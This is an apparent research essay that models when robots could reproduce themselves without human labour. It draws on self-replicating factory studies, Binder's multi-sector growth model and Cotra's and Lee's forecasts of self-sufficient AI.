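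dR/dt = (H + qR)/L − dR

The total labour is H + qR workers. Dividing it by L gives the number of robots made each year, and the last term subtracts those that wear out.

With no people, H is zero, and the number of robots grows only if q is greater than dL. A robot lasts 1/d years on average, so it contributes q/d worker-years to robot-making over its life. Each new robot takes L worker-years to make, so a robot makes q/(dL) new robots in its lifetime, and the population grows only if that number is above one. Epidemiologists apply the same test to a disease, which spreads only if each case causes more than one new case.

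If each robot makes less than one replacement, the stock levels off at H/(dL − q), where production just covers wear, and robots do a share q/(dL) of the labour. When q is between dL/2 and dL, robots do more than half of the labour, but their numbers would still gradually fall to zero without people.

The model also gives the time it takes to reach the half-share threshold. Without wear, starting from no robots, the number after t years is

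R = (H/q)(e^(qt/L) − 1)

Robots supply as much labour as people when qR equals H, which happens after 0.693 × L/q years. This time doesn't depend on H, because doubling the number of people doubles both the rate at which robots are built and the amount of human labour they have to match.

For example, suppose each robot takes half a worker-year to make, adds 0.6 workers' worth of labour, and never wears out. If 8,000 people start making robots, they make 16,000 a year, about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. Robots match the human labour when there are about 13,300 of them, which takes seven months. If a tenth of them wore out each year, it would still take about seven months.

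The weak point of this example is its value for q. A capable robot that worked day and night could do far more than 0.6 of a person's work, but one used only for trade-fair demonstrations adds nothing to robot-making. Few of today's humanoids work in factories, so the average q must be close to zero. If q were 0.01 and robots lasted ten years, they would never do more than a fifth of the work. A robot that took more human labour to supervise than it saved would have a negative q.

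### Why no number of robots marks the threshold

Suppose the same 8,000 people make a worse robot, which adds only 0.2 workers' worth of labour and lasts two years on average. Robots pass the half-share threshold after almost three years, when there are 40,000 of them. The stock levels off at 160,000, with robots doing 80% of the labour. If the people then left, the robots would make 64,000 new ones a year while 80,000 a year wore out, so they couldn't sustain their numbers as the 13,300 robots in the first example can.

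A robot's working life matters as much as its skill. The table shows the smallest q that meets each condition, assuming a robot takes half a worker-year to make.

| Average working life | For robots to end up doing over half the labour | For robots to sustain themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Doubling a robot's life has the same effect on the self-sustaining condition as doubling the work it does each year. Tesla's trouble with fragile hands could therefore matter as much as the quality of its software. But a longer life isn't always better if it makes the robot harder to build. If a robot took half as much labour to make and lasted half as long, dL would stay the same, but each robot could make new ones twice as fast while it lasted. This fits Binder's argument that a fast-growing economy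 would choose cheap machines that wear out sooner.

Hiring can delay the half-share threshold, because robots must catch up with a growing human workforce. In the first example, they would need about eight months instead of seven if the number of people doubled every year. If it doubled every six months, robots would need a q above about 0.35 to ever reach half of the labour, even if they never wore out. Human-run expansion at the recent pace of humanoid production could therefore keep the robots' share low for years. Hiring doesn't affect the self-sustaining condition, which doesn't include H.

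Build time also delays the crossing. If each robot entered service six months after people and robots did the work of making it, the first example would take 15 months instead of seven. The delay doesn't change the self-sustaining condition, because when the number of robots is just holding steady, the workforce six months ago was the same size as today's.

Owners can change q by choosing where robots work, even if the technology doesn't improve. Forethought expects that autonomous robots may at first specialise in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable. If companies instead sold nearly all of them to warehouses, q would be low and people might keep making most robots. The robots could still be able to sustain themselves if they were reassigned to making robots, so the self-sustaining threshold could come before the half-share threshold.

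### Machinery, materials and difficult jobs

The model's only input is labour, but robots also need tools and buildings. Suppose each robot's tools and buildings took three worker-years to make, and a twentieth of them wears out each year. Replacing what wears out then takes 0.15 worker-years of labour a year. If the robot itself takes half a worker-year to make and lasts ten years, replacing it takes another 0.05 worker-years a year. The robot's q would have to be above 0.2 to cover both, which is four times the figure in the table.

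Having to build more machinery would also slow growth. In the first example, robot production grows at a rate of 1.2 a year, much faster than the 0.79 that Binder finds for American industry when it has to copy all its machinery too. Parts could also run short. Production would pass 500,000 robots a year in less than three years, and today's output of precision reducers is enough for only about that many, even if humanoids got all of it.

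A more basic problem is that q treats robot and human labour as interchangeable. Real robots do some jobs well and can't do others at all. Repair is difficult to automate, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places. Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside a machine, are still assembled mostly by hand. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can route a whole harness from end to end. If robots did 99% of the labour but only people could do the wiring, the production line would still stop without people.

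### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra deals with this problem by defining three stages of automation according to what would happen if either the machines or the people disappeared. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something on their own, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person working with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

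| Threshold | Test | Condition in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can produce something alone | q is above zero |
| Half-share | Robots supply over half of the labour | qR is greater than H |
| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | qR is greater than H |
| Self-sustaining | Robots alone can replace those that wear out | q is at least dL |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | Never |

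In the model, parity and the half-share threshold coincide because robots and people do the same work. Supremacy never occurs because an extra person always adds some labour. It could occur only in a model where people also reduced output, for example by making machines wait for them.

In a real industry, the half-share threshold could come long before adequacy. If robots did 95% of the labour but only people could repair the machines, output would eventually fall to zero without people. Adequacy also isn't enough for robots to sustain their numbers. A group of robots that made 10 new ones a year while 20 wore out would be adequate, but it would shrink.

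It may be hard to tell when an industry passes these points. Cotra argues that nobody would hand AI research over to AI systems as soon as they were barely able to do it, so people might not notice when the systems reached that level. The same is likely true in manufacturing, where a company would have to send its workers home and risk stopping production to find out.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population. This is a stricter form of the self-sustaining threshold, because the AI systems would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely. They would need to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with pollution from their own industry, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Robots could pass the self-sustaining threshold under present conditions without being able to do any of this. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a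 few jobs and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace them.

### Closure and "vitamins"

In the design of self-copying factories, closure is the share of its own parts, materials and work that a system can supply. The NASA team studied this in the summer of 1980 by designing a factory for the Moon, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. In the version that Freitas and Zachary describe, a 100-ton "seed" lands and takes a year to set itself up as a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across, under a roof of solar panels. Robots mine the soil, a chemical plant extracts the useful elements, and other machines make and assemble parts. The factory then produces 100 tons of its own components each year.

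Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Closure of information means that the factory can control its own work. They also ask whether the factory can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that could make all its parts, but more slowly than they wore out, would fail on speed. This is the same failure as q being below dL in the simple model.

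Full closure is difficult because making one missing part can require others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a machine that makes them, and that machine may contain other parts that the factory can't make. The list of missing parts stops growing only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part. If each adds 0.8, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 5,000 and stops. The list must end for industry on Earth as a whole, since it already makes all the machines it uses to make other machines. The NASA team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

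The last few per cent of closure can also require much more raw material. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements for one kilogram of product. A factory needed between 2 and 14 kilograms for closure above 90%. For full closure, a factory designed to use only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms, and one that used the same mix of elements as American industry needed almost 3,000. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call these imports "vitamins" because the system needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them.

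Importing some parts, known as vitamins, is a sensible way to save money on a Moon base, but it can make closure figures misleading. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that a factory could make 99% of its mass locally and still depend completely on imported electronics, seals and catalysts for the last 1%. It proposes stating how long such a system could run without deliveries, which seems more informative than a percentage.

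*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates robots turning an asteroid into the frame of a space station. Over 12 years, the number of robots grows from four to 3,000. They make their legs and frames from local material, but every robot needs circuit boards from Earth, so the supply of these vitamins limits how many robots can be built.

Some designs also import human labour. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, writes that nobody has built a self-replicating factory and that one may not be feasible for a long time. Shubov proposes a "guided" factory that would keep human operators and get its most complicated machinery from Earth. It could double many times, but it would need more operators as it grew, so it would never become self-sustaining in that form.

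A factory on Earth can buy its "vitamins", the inputs it can't produce itself, from other factories, and the world as a whole already makes every part it needs. But machines can't yet replace the human labour. If robots could do everything except wiring and repair, those jobs would be the vitamins.

### When people still do one task in 20

Robot production could grow a great deal even if people still had to do a few of the jobs. Binder's figure is 20-fold growth for an industry in which people still do one task in 20. To see where this comes from, suppose 100 people make robots, and the work consists of 20 tasks that take equal amounts of labour, so five people do each task. If robots learn 19 of the tasks and the 95 people who did them move to the last one, 100 people will do the task that five did before, which is enough to support 20 times the output.

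If people have to do a fraction s of the labour, output can grow by a factor of 1/s before the supply of human labour limits it. If they do 1%, it can grow 100-fold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts maintenance and repair occupations at 18% of manual work, and manual work at a third of all labour. If these occupations were the only jobs left for people, they would make up about 6% of all labour, and output could grow about 17-fold.

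This assumes that anybody can learn the remaining job. If only a quarter of the 95 freed workers could, about 29 people would do the last task, and output could grow less than sixfold. Repair is a skilled trade, and repairers have to be near the machines, so growth well below 20-fold seems more realistic. Binder expects that somebody would probably have automated the last tasks by the time output had grown 20-fold, which is plausible because the incentive would be very strong.

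Throughout this growth, robots would do 95% of the labour, far above the half-share threshold. They would still be below adequacy, because the factory could produce nothing without the human task. The people doing that one job could therefore halt the robot industry even when it was huge and growing very fast.

### The economists' version

Economists have a more general condition for whether robots can take over their own production. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, model an economy in which it takes machinery and labour to produce robot services, and either people or robots can supply the labour. Their test is to imagine that machinery is free and robots do all the labour. Producing one unit of robot services must then use up less than one unit of robot services. In symbols, for a robot sector with a single task:

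lim (η → 0) c(η, 1/ν) < 1

Here c is the cost of a unit of robot services, measured in robot services, and η is the rental price of machinery. The productivity of robots in making robots, ν, is the amount of labour that one unit of robot services can supply to that work.

The simple model's condition has the same form. Keeping one robot at work for a year uses up d robots, and replacing them takes dL/q years of one robot's labour, which must be less than one. Unlike the simple model, Ray and Mookherjee's model also lets producers use more machinery and less labour.

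Their condition is harder to meet when machinery is less able to replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is one or more, the condition always holds, because enough machinery can reduce the labour in a robot to almost nothing. In their worked example the elasticity is a half and the cost with free machinery is 1/(2ν), so the condition holds only if ν is greater than a half. By their general formula, an elasticity of a quarter would raise that cut-off to about 0.79.

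If the condition holds and people save enough, income in the model grows without limit, even with no new technology. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages may still rise. If the condition fails, making robots still requires people, so robots become more expensive as wages rise, which slows automation. Under some further assumptions, labour then keeps a lasting share of income.

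Ray and Mookherjee also consider goods that always need a person, such as live music or handmade pottery. Income can still grow without limit, as long as people aren't indispensable in making robots, machinery and the other things that producers need. This supports Binder's view that the jobs people usually argue about, such as waiting tables and teaching, don't decide whether machines can multiply. Even one job in the robot supply chain that still needs a person could limit that multiplication more than millions of jobs outside it.

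But the main results assume that robots are technically able to do every task, so whether they do depends only on cost. Ray and Mookherjee defend this assumption by saying that "the technology is already upon us". That claim was bold in 2021 and is still too strong for work such as routing a wire harness. Their condition can be used to test whether robots that can do every job would be cheap enough to make one another, but not whether robots will learn the last few jobs.

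## The path from human-built to robot-built capital

When robots first became able to do every job, people would still be building nearly everything. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years from that point to double, and about two more to double again. In 2026, robots are a long way from being able to do every job.

### What robots build in 2026

Robots have assembled other robots in routine production for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc planned to run its 1980 robot plant with 100 supervisors. Since 2001 it has operated a "dark factory" near Mount Fuji, where robots assemble Fanuc robots day and night without lighting or heating, according to *Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from the business school IMD. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open day at the company's compound, where more than 2,700 robots were at work in 20 factories.

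IMD says the plant runs without human supervision, but people still do jobs such as preventive maintenance and high-level programming, according to the trade publication Industrial Automation India. Assembly is also only a small part of the labour that goes into a robot, so a robot maker could automate all of its assembly and remain far below the half-share threshold.

Using robots to assemble robots has not made their numbers explode either. Forethought reports that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One reason, Binder explains, is that industrial arms have been strong and precise for half a century but could not see or think. Engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was too expensive for a repair crew that faces a different fault every day, though affordable for a company making large numbers of similar robots.

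Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. Tesla and Figure plan to use them on their own production lines, but for now people build nearly all of them.

Drilling is the most advanced example of robots working on data-centre building sites. The toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics ran a pilot with a large cloud company, using a fleet of robots that drill holes in concrete floors. The holes anchor the server racks and the supports for overhead pipes and cables, so a late or misplaced hole delays several other trades. According to Data Center Frontier, the robots drilled more than 90,000 holes up to ten times faster than usual and with 99.97% accuracy, which would mean about 27 holes were wrong.

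The pilot reportedly saved about 80 weeks across ten projects, or eight weeks each, roughly a tenth of the 18 to 24 months it usually takes to build the shell of an American data centre. These figures come from companies that want to sell the robots, and "up to" ten times faster may apply only in the best conditions. Even so, they suggest that automating one narrow task can shorten a large project if many other tasks depend on it.

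Robots could also mark out the floor, fit anchors and check the finished work, but Data Center Frontier presents these as next steps. In operating data centres, the easiest job for robots is patrolling for leaks and hot spots. Connecting cables and swapping server parts are still difficult, and a small mistake could cause an outage. Data Center Frontier expects robots to start doing simple handling tasks with partial autonomy between early 2028 and early 2030. The difficulty with cables is particularly important because electrical work is a large part of the cost of building a data centre.

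### AI managers and human hands

AI could speed up physical production before robots are ready to do the work. Forethought expects a first stage in which AI systems direct human workers. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to find better ways to run a factory, and could coordinate many people on a complicated project. This needs no new robots, so companies could introduce it quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

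Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The estimate multiplies three gains: workers become twice as productive, organisations three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The figure for workers comes partly from studies of people doing the same job. In one set of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Forethought extends this to three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times using data from a similar study. If performance is normally distributed, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Advice could help people plan their work and avoid mistakes, but it can't give them strength or years of practice, so raising the average worker to that level seems optimistic. However, Forethought also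 thinks AI might find better methods than any that workers use today.

Evidence for the threefold gain from better management is weaker. Forethought takes it from papers in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. But firms differ in productivity for many reasons, and better advice can't remove all of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI could close only about a third of the 50% gap between the best plants and the average, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. That would raise the average plant's output by around 15%.

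The first two gains also overlap. A firm with excellent workers shows up in the data as a productive firm, so multiplying the two figures counts some of the improvement twice.

Forethought gives no data for the last doubling. It says the number of manual workers could "easily" double as AI took over office jobs and people moved to physical ones. On the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, manual tasks make up about a third of labour, so doubling the manual workforce would take half of everyone who now does something else. Binder agrees about the direction, and thinks more people might move into factories during an investment boom while idle and underused plants raised production. But the new workers would need machines. A plant that now runs one shift could put them on a second and third, whereas a steelworks or chip plant that already runs all night couldn't.

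If better workers multiplied output by 1.5, better management by 1.15 and extra workers by 2, output would rise about 3.5-fold. This is still a guess, but it relies less on average people matching the very best. Even this gain would need far more ore, steel and electricity, so mines and power plants would probably limit output first.

With AIs directing them, people would build robots and factories faster, but they would still do all the manual work. Forethought expects robots to then take over this work gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have the greatest advantage. Many of the first robots may be humanoids because existing equipment fits the human body. People might also keep operating the old machines while factories make new ones designed for robots.

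### A robot sector that starts small

Binder begins with a simple model of what happens once machines can do everything. Investors set up a group of fully automated factories that reinvest all their output. Each year the old economy also hands over a fixed share of what it produces. If K is the capital of the automated sector, then

dK/dt = gK + sY

Here g is the self-reproduction rate, Y is the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant, and s is the share it hands over. Starting from nothing, the automated sector's capital after t years is

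K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing $1 a year takes $k of capital, this happens when K equals kY, or after

t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g

years. In Binder's results, total output doubles in about five years if the old economy hands over 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if it hands over only 0.1%. With a g of 0.6 and capital worth three years of output, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years, which is close.

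Cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about eight years, because a sector 130 times smaller needs about seven more doublings to catch up, and each takes 14 months. The growth rate g matters much more. If it were 0.3, the two times would be 6.9 and 22.7 years.

The upper figure of 13% is roughly what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing. It is too high for a sustained transfer, because much of that investment replaces things that wear out. If the automated sector took all of it, the old economy would shrink, but the model holds the old economy constant. A share of 2% may be a better illustration. The largest American technology companies are spending about that share of US GDP on computing in 2026, and a transfer of that size would double total output in about seven and a half years.

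### Changing what the economy makes

A more serious problem with the simple model is that investors can't buy machines that nobody makes. Machinery is only 1.1% of American output, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but would be 17.1% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. If investors tried to spend a tenth of GDP on machine tools next year, they would mostly push up the price.

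Binder's full model therefore divides the economy into 71 sectors. Every sector has a stock of capital that limits how much it can make. An imaginary planner decides from moment to moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. For every product, the planner has to obey the same rule:

new capital ≤ output − inputs used up − replacements − consumption

Suppose an economy makes 100 machines a year and 90 of them replace worn-out ones, leaving ten for expansion. The planner can put those ten in machine shops, which will provide more machines to install next year, or in power plants, which will provide more electricity but no extra machines. The model includes thousands of such choices, and a computer solves them together to find the fastest path to a large economy with the ideal mix.

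A planner's final goal makes little difference to what gets built in the early years. A planner who ultimately wanted more electricity, or more shoes, would first build up the sectors that let everything grow quickly, and would switch to electricity or shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway, because on a long journey it is worth driving out of your way to reach the motorway, even if it doesn't pass your destination.

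Binder keeps consumption at today's level, so living standards don't fall during the transition. Net exports also stay the same, and all the extra production has to come from American factories. The sectors grow at very different speeds. Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start small. Construction takes longer, and utilities, which are mainly electricity, take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each extra unit of output.

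The table shows how many years utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their present output, with no construction delays.

| Labour and running hours | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment runs as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, equipment runs as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, equipment runs round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

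Binder uses utilities to measure the whole economy because everything else needs energy. With equipment running round the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has almost reached its fastest-growing mix, with which this 71-sector version doubles in just under a year. Most of the extra time in the first doubling is spent building the industries that make machines and metal.

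The 2.4-year figure assumes that every plant runs day and night from the start, when there would be hardly any robots, so people would have to work the extra shifts. AI managers and former office workers might make that possible in some factories, but not in all of them at once. A more realistic path would begin near the 4.3-year case and move towards the 2.4-year case as robots arrived.

The speed of the transition also depends on the type of power plant. The model assumes today's methods, so most of the new electricity comes from fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the payback time of today's American power generation at about a month, compared with 1.6 years for solar power. Building mostly solar plants would therefore slow the sector that is already slowest. Binder has not published a mostly solar version of the transition, which could take considerably longer than four years.

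### How many robots there would be

In the round-the-clock version, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. After that it doubles about once a year. If each robot works as many hours as four people, 20 million would supply about as much labour as 80 million workers, which is around half the number of people employed in the United States.

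Robots take up a small part of the effort. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, slightly less than the largest American technology companies are spending on computing this year. At 1 kilowatt each, they would draw 20 gigawatts, about as much as all the AI data centres that Epoch AI covers. The planner has far more trouble producing enough metal and electricity for the rest of the economy.

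Binder found these numbers broadly comparable with Epoch AI's for 2030, citing output of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year as plausible after a demand shock. They would be hard to reach. In the third quarter of 2026, companies were making humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Starting from that rate, production would have to double every five and a half months for four years to put 20 million robots in service, even if none wore out. This is slightly faster than the trend from 2022 to 2025, and much of the growth would require more precision reducers than are made today.

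The model can't show a shortage of reducers, because their makers are grouped into a much broader sector, whose capacity the planner can use for whatever it needs. The same could be true of chips, as Binder acknowledged in a comment under the name djbinder. Until someone models these products separately, the robot numbers for the first few years are best treated as an upper limit. An automated industry doesn't have to use humanoids, though, and Binder expects much of the work to go to robotic arms, self-driving excavators and other machines that need fewer scarce parts.

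### Construction delays and saving

Binder then adds a delay between using resources and getting the new capital. Nothing is under construction when the model starts, so with a six-month lag no new capital enters service for the first six months. A real economy always has some factories half built, which would help a little at the beginning.

Binder puts the average lag at 0.3 to 0.5 years, based on lags of about six months for structures and five weeks for equipment. With these lags, the first doubling of utilities takes about four years instead of 2.4. Delays slow growth more here than in steady growth because the planner has to build things in order. Machine shops have to open before they can make equipment for steelworks, and the steelworks have to open before there is enough steel for power plants, so the delays add up.

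Binder gives every sector the same lag in these calculations, which probably understates how long power plants take to build. An average lag of six months means a build time of about a year, and many power plants take longer even without a queue for turbines or a grid connection. Since electricity is the slowest sector to double, its build time matters more than the average across sectors. Solar plants are faster to build than most, but they need much more capital.

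People would also want to consume some of the extra output. Holding consumption at today's level as the economy grows would mean saving more than 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Americans now invest about 18% of GDP, and Binder accepts that no real economy would keep consumption fixed for so long.

Binder tries two alternatives. In the first, consumption starts to grow after a year. It can't grow straight away because all the output some sectors can spare already goes to consumers. In a demanding case, utilities still double in about 3.2 years without construction delays. The second alternative limits saving to a fixed share of output. The table shows how long utilities take to double and quadruple under this limit, with equipment running round the clock.

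| Highest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 2.4 years, then 3.8 | 4.1 years, then 6.0 | 5.6 years, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 4.5 | 4.3 years, then 6.6 | 5.8 years, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 6.6 | 5.3 years, then 8.5 | 6.7 years, then over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed this up, because more money can't make the sectors that produce machines and metal expand any faster. Even an economy that consumed 80% of its output would double its utilities in under six years if there were no lags.

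The saving rate affects the second doubling more than the first. With a half-year lag, cutting it from 50% to 30% delays the first doubling by a year and the second by almost two. In Binder's results, economies that save 60% to 80% consume more than low-saving ones within a few years, and far more by the eighth year. Whether voters would wait for that gain is a political question, and Binder doubts that standard economic models of saving can predict their choice in such unusual conditions.

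### Why existing buildings and machines help so little

The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets in Binder's data, most of them in sectors that would be much smaller in the fastest-growing economy, such as housing, shops and health care. Binder lets the planner demolish existing capital and recover part of its value. For example, the planner might reuse a car factory's building and some of its machinery. This saves a few months at most compared with building everything from scratch, even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value.

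One reason is that people are using most of this capital, so the planner can't close a hospital or a bakery without lowering living standards. The other reason is that the largest surplus is in housing, which can't be turned into industrial equipment such as a rolling mill. Letting people put off buying cars, fridges and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, because these make up less than 2% of consumption.

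Forethought expects existing capital to matter more because companies could convert old factories to make robots, and by the time they needed new ones, better robot technology would have made them cheaper to build. Binder's model can't include that benefit because it keeps technology fixed.

The two views also differ because they measure different things. Tesla replaced car lines with robot lines at Fremont in less than six months, so converting factories could well deliver the first few million robots sooner. Conversion would speed up electricity supply much less, because there is no large stock of idle buildings that can easily become power plants. Companies could therefore have many more robots in the early years without the whole economy doubling much sooner.

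### What the model leaves out

A planner who knows the best path and follows it perfectly will always do better than real investors, who have to find it through prices. In Binder's account of how this might go, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive at first. Companies would learn from those prices what to expand, but only after the prices had risen, and some would hesitate, as turbine makers did at first in the data-centre boom.

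Binder also leaves out the time investors would take to accept that automation works, and the time robots would need to learn to build well. Both would add to the four or five years, and the first automated power plant would probably take longer than the hundredth. Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that adopting AGI workers would be more like hiring skilled staff than like adopting cars or trains. This argument is more convincing for office work than for a steelworks, which has to install the robots before it can use them.

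Other omissions make the modelled growth too slow. Companies will start expanding before automation is complete. If AI systems were directing workers and robots were doing a large share of factory work before then, the country would begin full automation with more machine tools, robots and power plants than it had in 2017. Spending on data centres has already led turbine makers to add capacity. A single country could also import machinery, which the model doesn't allow, although the world as a whole couldn't.

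The economists Jones and Tonetti study an economy that automates its tasks gradually, and find that growth speeds up slowly because some tasks, which they call weak links, hold back everything else. Suppose production needs two kinds of task in equal measure, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If machines made the first kind free, output might only double, because people would still do the second kind at the same speed.

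This is consistent with Binder, whose model starts after the last weak link has gone. This also suggests that in the years before that point, many tasks could be automated while total output grows only a little faster. In that case the country would have built little extra capacity in advance, and Binder's assumption that it starts with something like today's economy would be about right.

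## When the threshold might be crossed, and why forecasters disagree

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have both estimated when AI systems and their machines could carry on without people, and their median dates are about 40 years apart. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten, or by early 2036. In his exchange with Cotra, Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

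Both forecasts are for Cotra's strict version of the self-sustaining threshold, not for the half-share threshold, which robots might pass years earlier.

At the start of 2026, Cotra also gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of that year. This would most likely require an AI that outperformed the world's leading expert in every field, which Cotra thought had a 5% chance of arriving in 2026. If self-sufficiency nearly always depends on such an AI, these figures imply that one arriving in 2026 would have about even odds of becoming self-sufficient by the end of the year. It would have to use the 10,000 or so humanoids that companies were then making each year, or other machines already in place. Probabilities this small are rough, but they suggest that Cotra doesn't expect physical construction to hold back a very capable AI for long, although people need at least six months to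 build a robot factory, even in China.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI research will change before physical production does. Within a couple of years, AI systems would be barely able to do AI research alone. A couple of years later they would contribute more than the human researchers, and within another year, by about 2031, they would do better working without them. Such systems could learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than today's AI needs, so the remaining work would mainly be to install AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control.

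Some forecasts have even earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have estimated when robots will gain some of the skills they would need to cross the threshold. The median forecast for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030. The table lists three other Metaculus questions.

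| What the robot must do | Estimate | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a personal computer on its own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% chance | 112 | July 2026 |
| Do general household work reliably | August 2032 | 53 | October 2025 |
| Change a baby's nappy safely and unassisted | July 2041 | 18 | October 2025 |

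The 74% on Metaculus is up from 45% for the same question in October 2025. The household estimate on Metaculus ranges from April 2029 to June 2038. These dates are much closer to Cotra's than to Lee's, but few people made the forecasts, and a robot that can tidy a kitchen may be far from able to maintain a steelworks.

### Whether minds or bodies hold robots back

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because they lack intelligence, as was the case with self-driving cars. If so, better software could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it.

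Robot companies hope to repeat machine learning's success with speech, images and text by training on videos of people using their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that engineers carefully prepared the data behind those earlier successes. Speech systems, for example, use methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs.

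Videos of hands don't record force or touch. A camera can record where someone's fingers go when they pick up an egg, but not how hard they press. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick up objects, but these don't record pressure. Companies also train robots by having people control them remotely, but the operators get little or no sense of touch. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel but far too crude to plug in a cable.

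The hardware is also a problem. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, despite decades of attempts. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but he has also built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them.

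But robots may not need to copy the human hand. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions the argument that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the best recent survey of robot skills, gives some support to both sides. It reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The company claims 99% reliability at human speed, even though the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots can't do delicate work at all. But no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC, where there is little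 room and the robot can't see well.

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations use a robot that engineers trained for one task in one setting. Poor transfer sounds like Cotra's problem of bad brains, but it might happen because the training data contains no touch. Brooks would then be right too, since better software can't recover information that no sensor recorded.

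Speed matters less because robots can work 20 hours a day, though they usually take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. At a quarter of human speed, a robot working 140 hours a week would do 35 hours of human work, almost as much as a full-time employee. At a tenth of human speed, it would do 14 hours. In the simple model of robots making robots, where each takes half a worker-year to make, even the slower robot would do enough work to replace itself if it lasted two years and could do every job.

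In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. Lee's median is more than 30 years after that, so the wait for better hands can't fully explain why it is so late.

### Wear and repair

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If an elbow motor wore out after a week and the robot had to go back to the factory, nobody could use it profitably.

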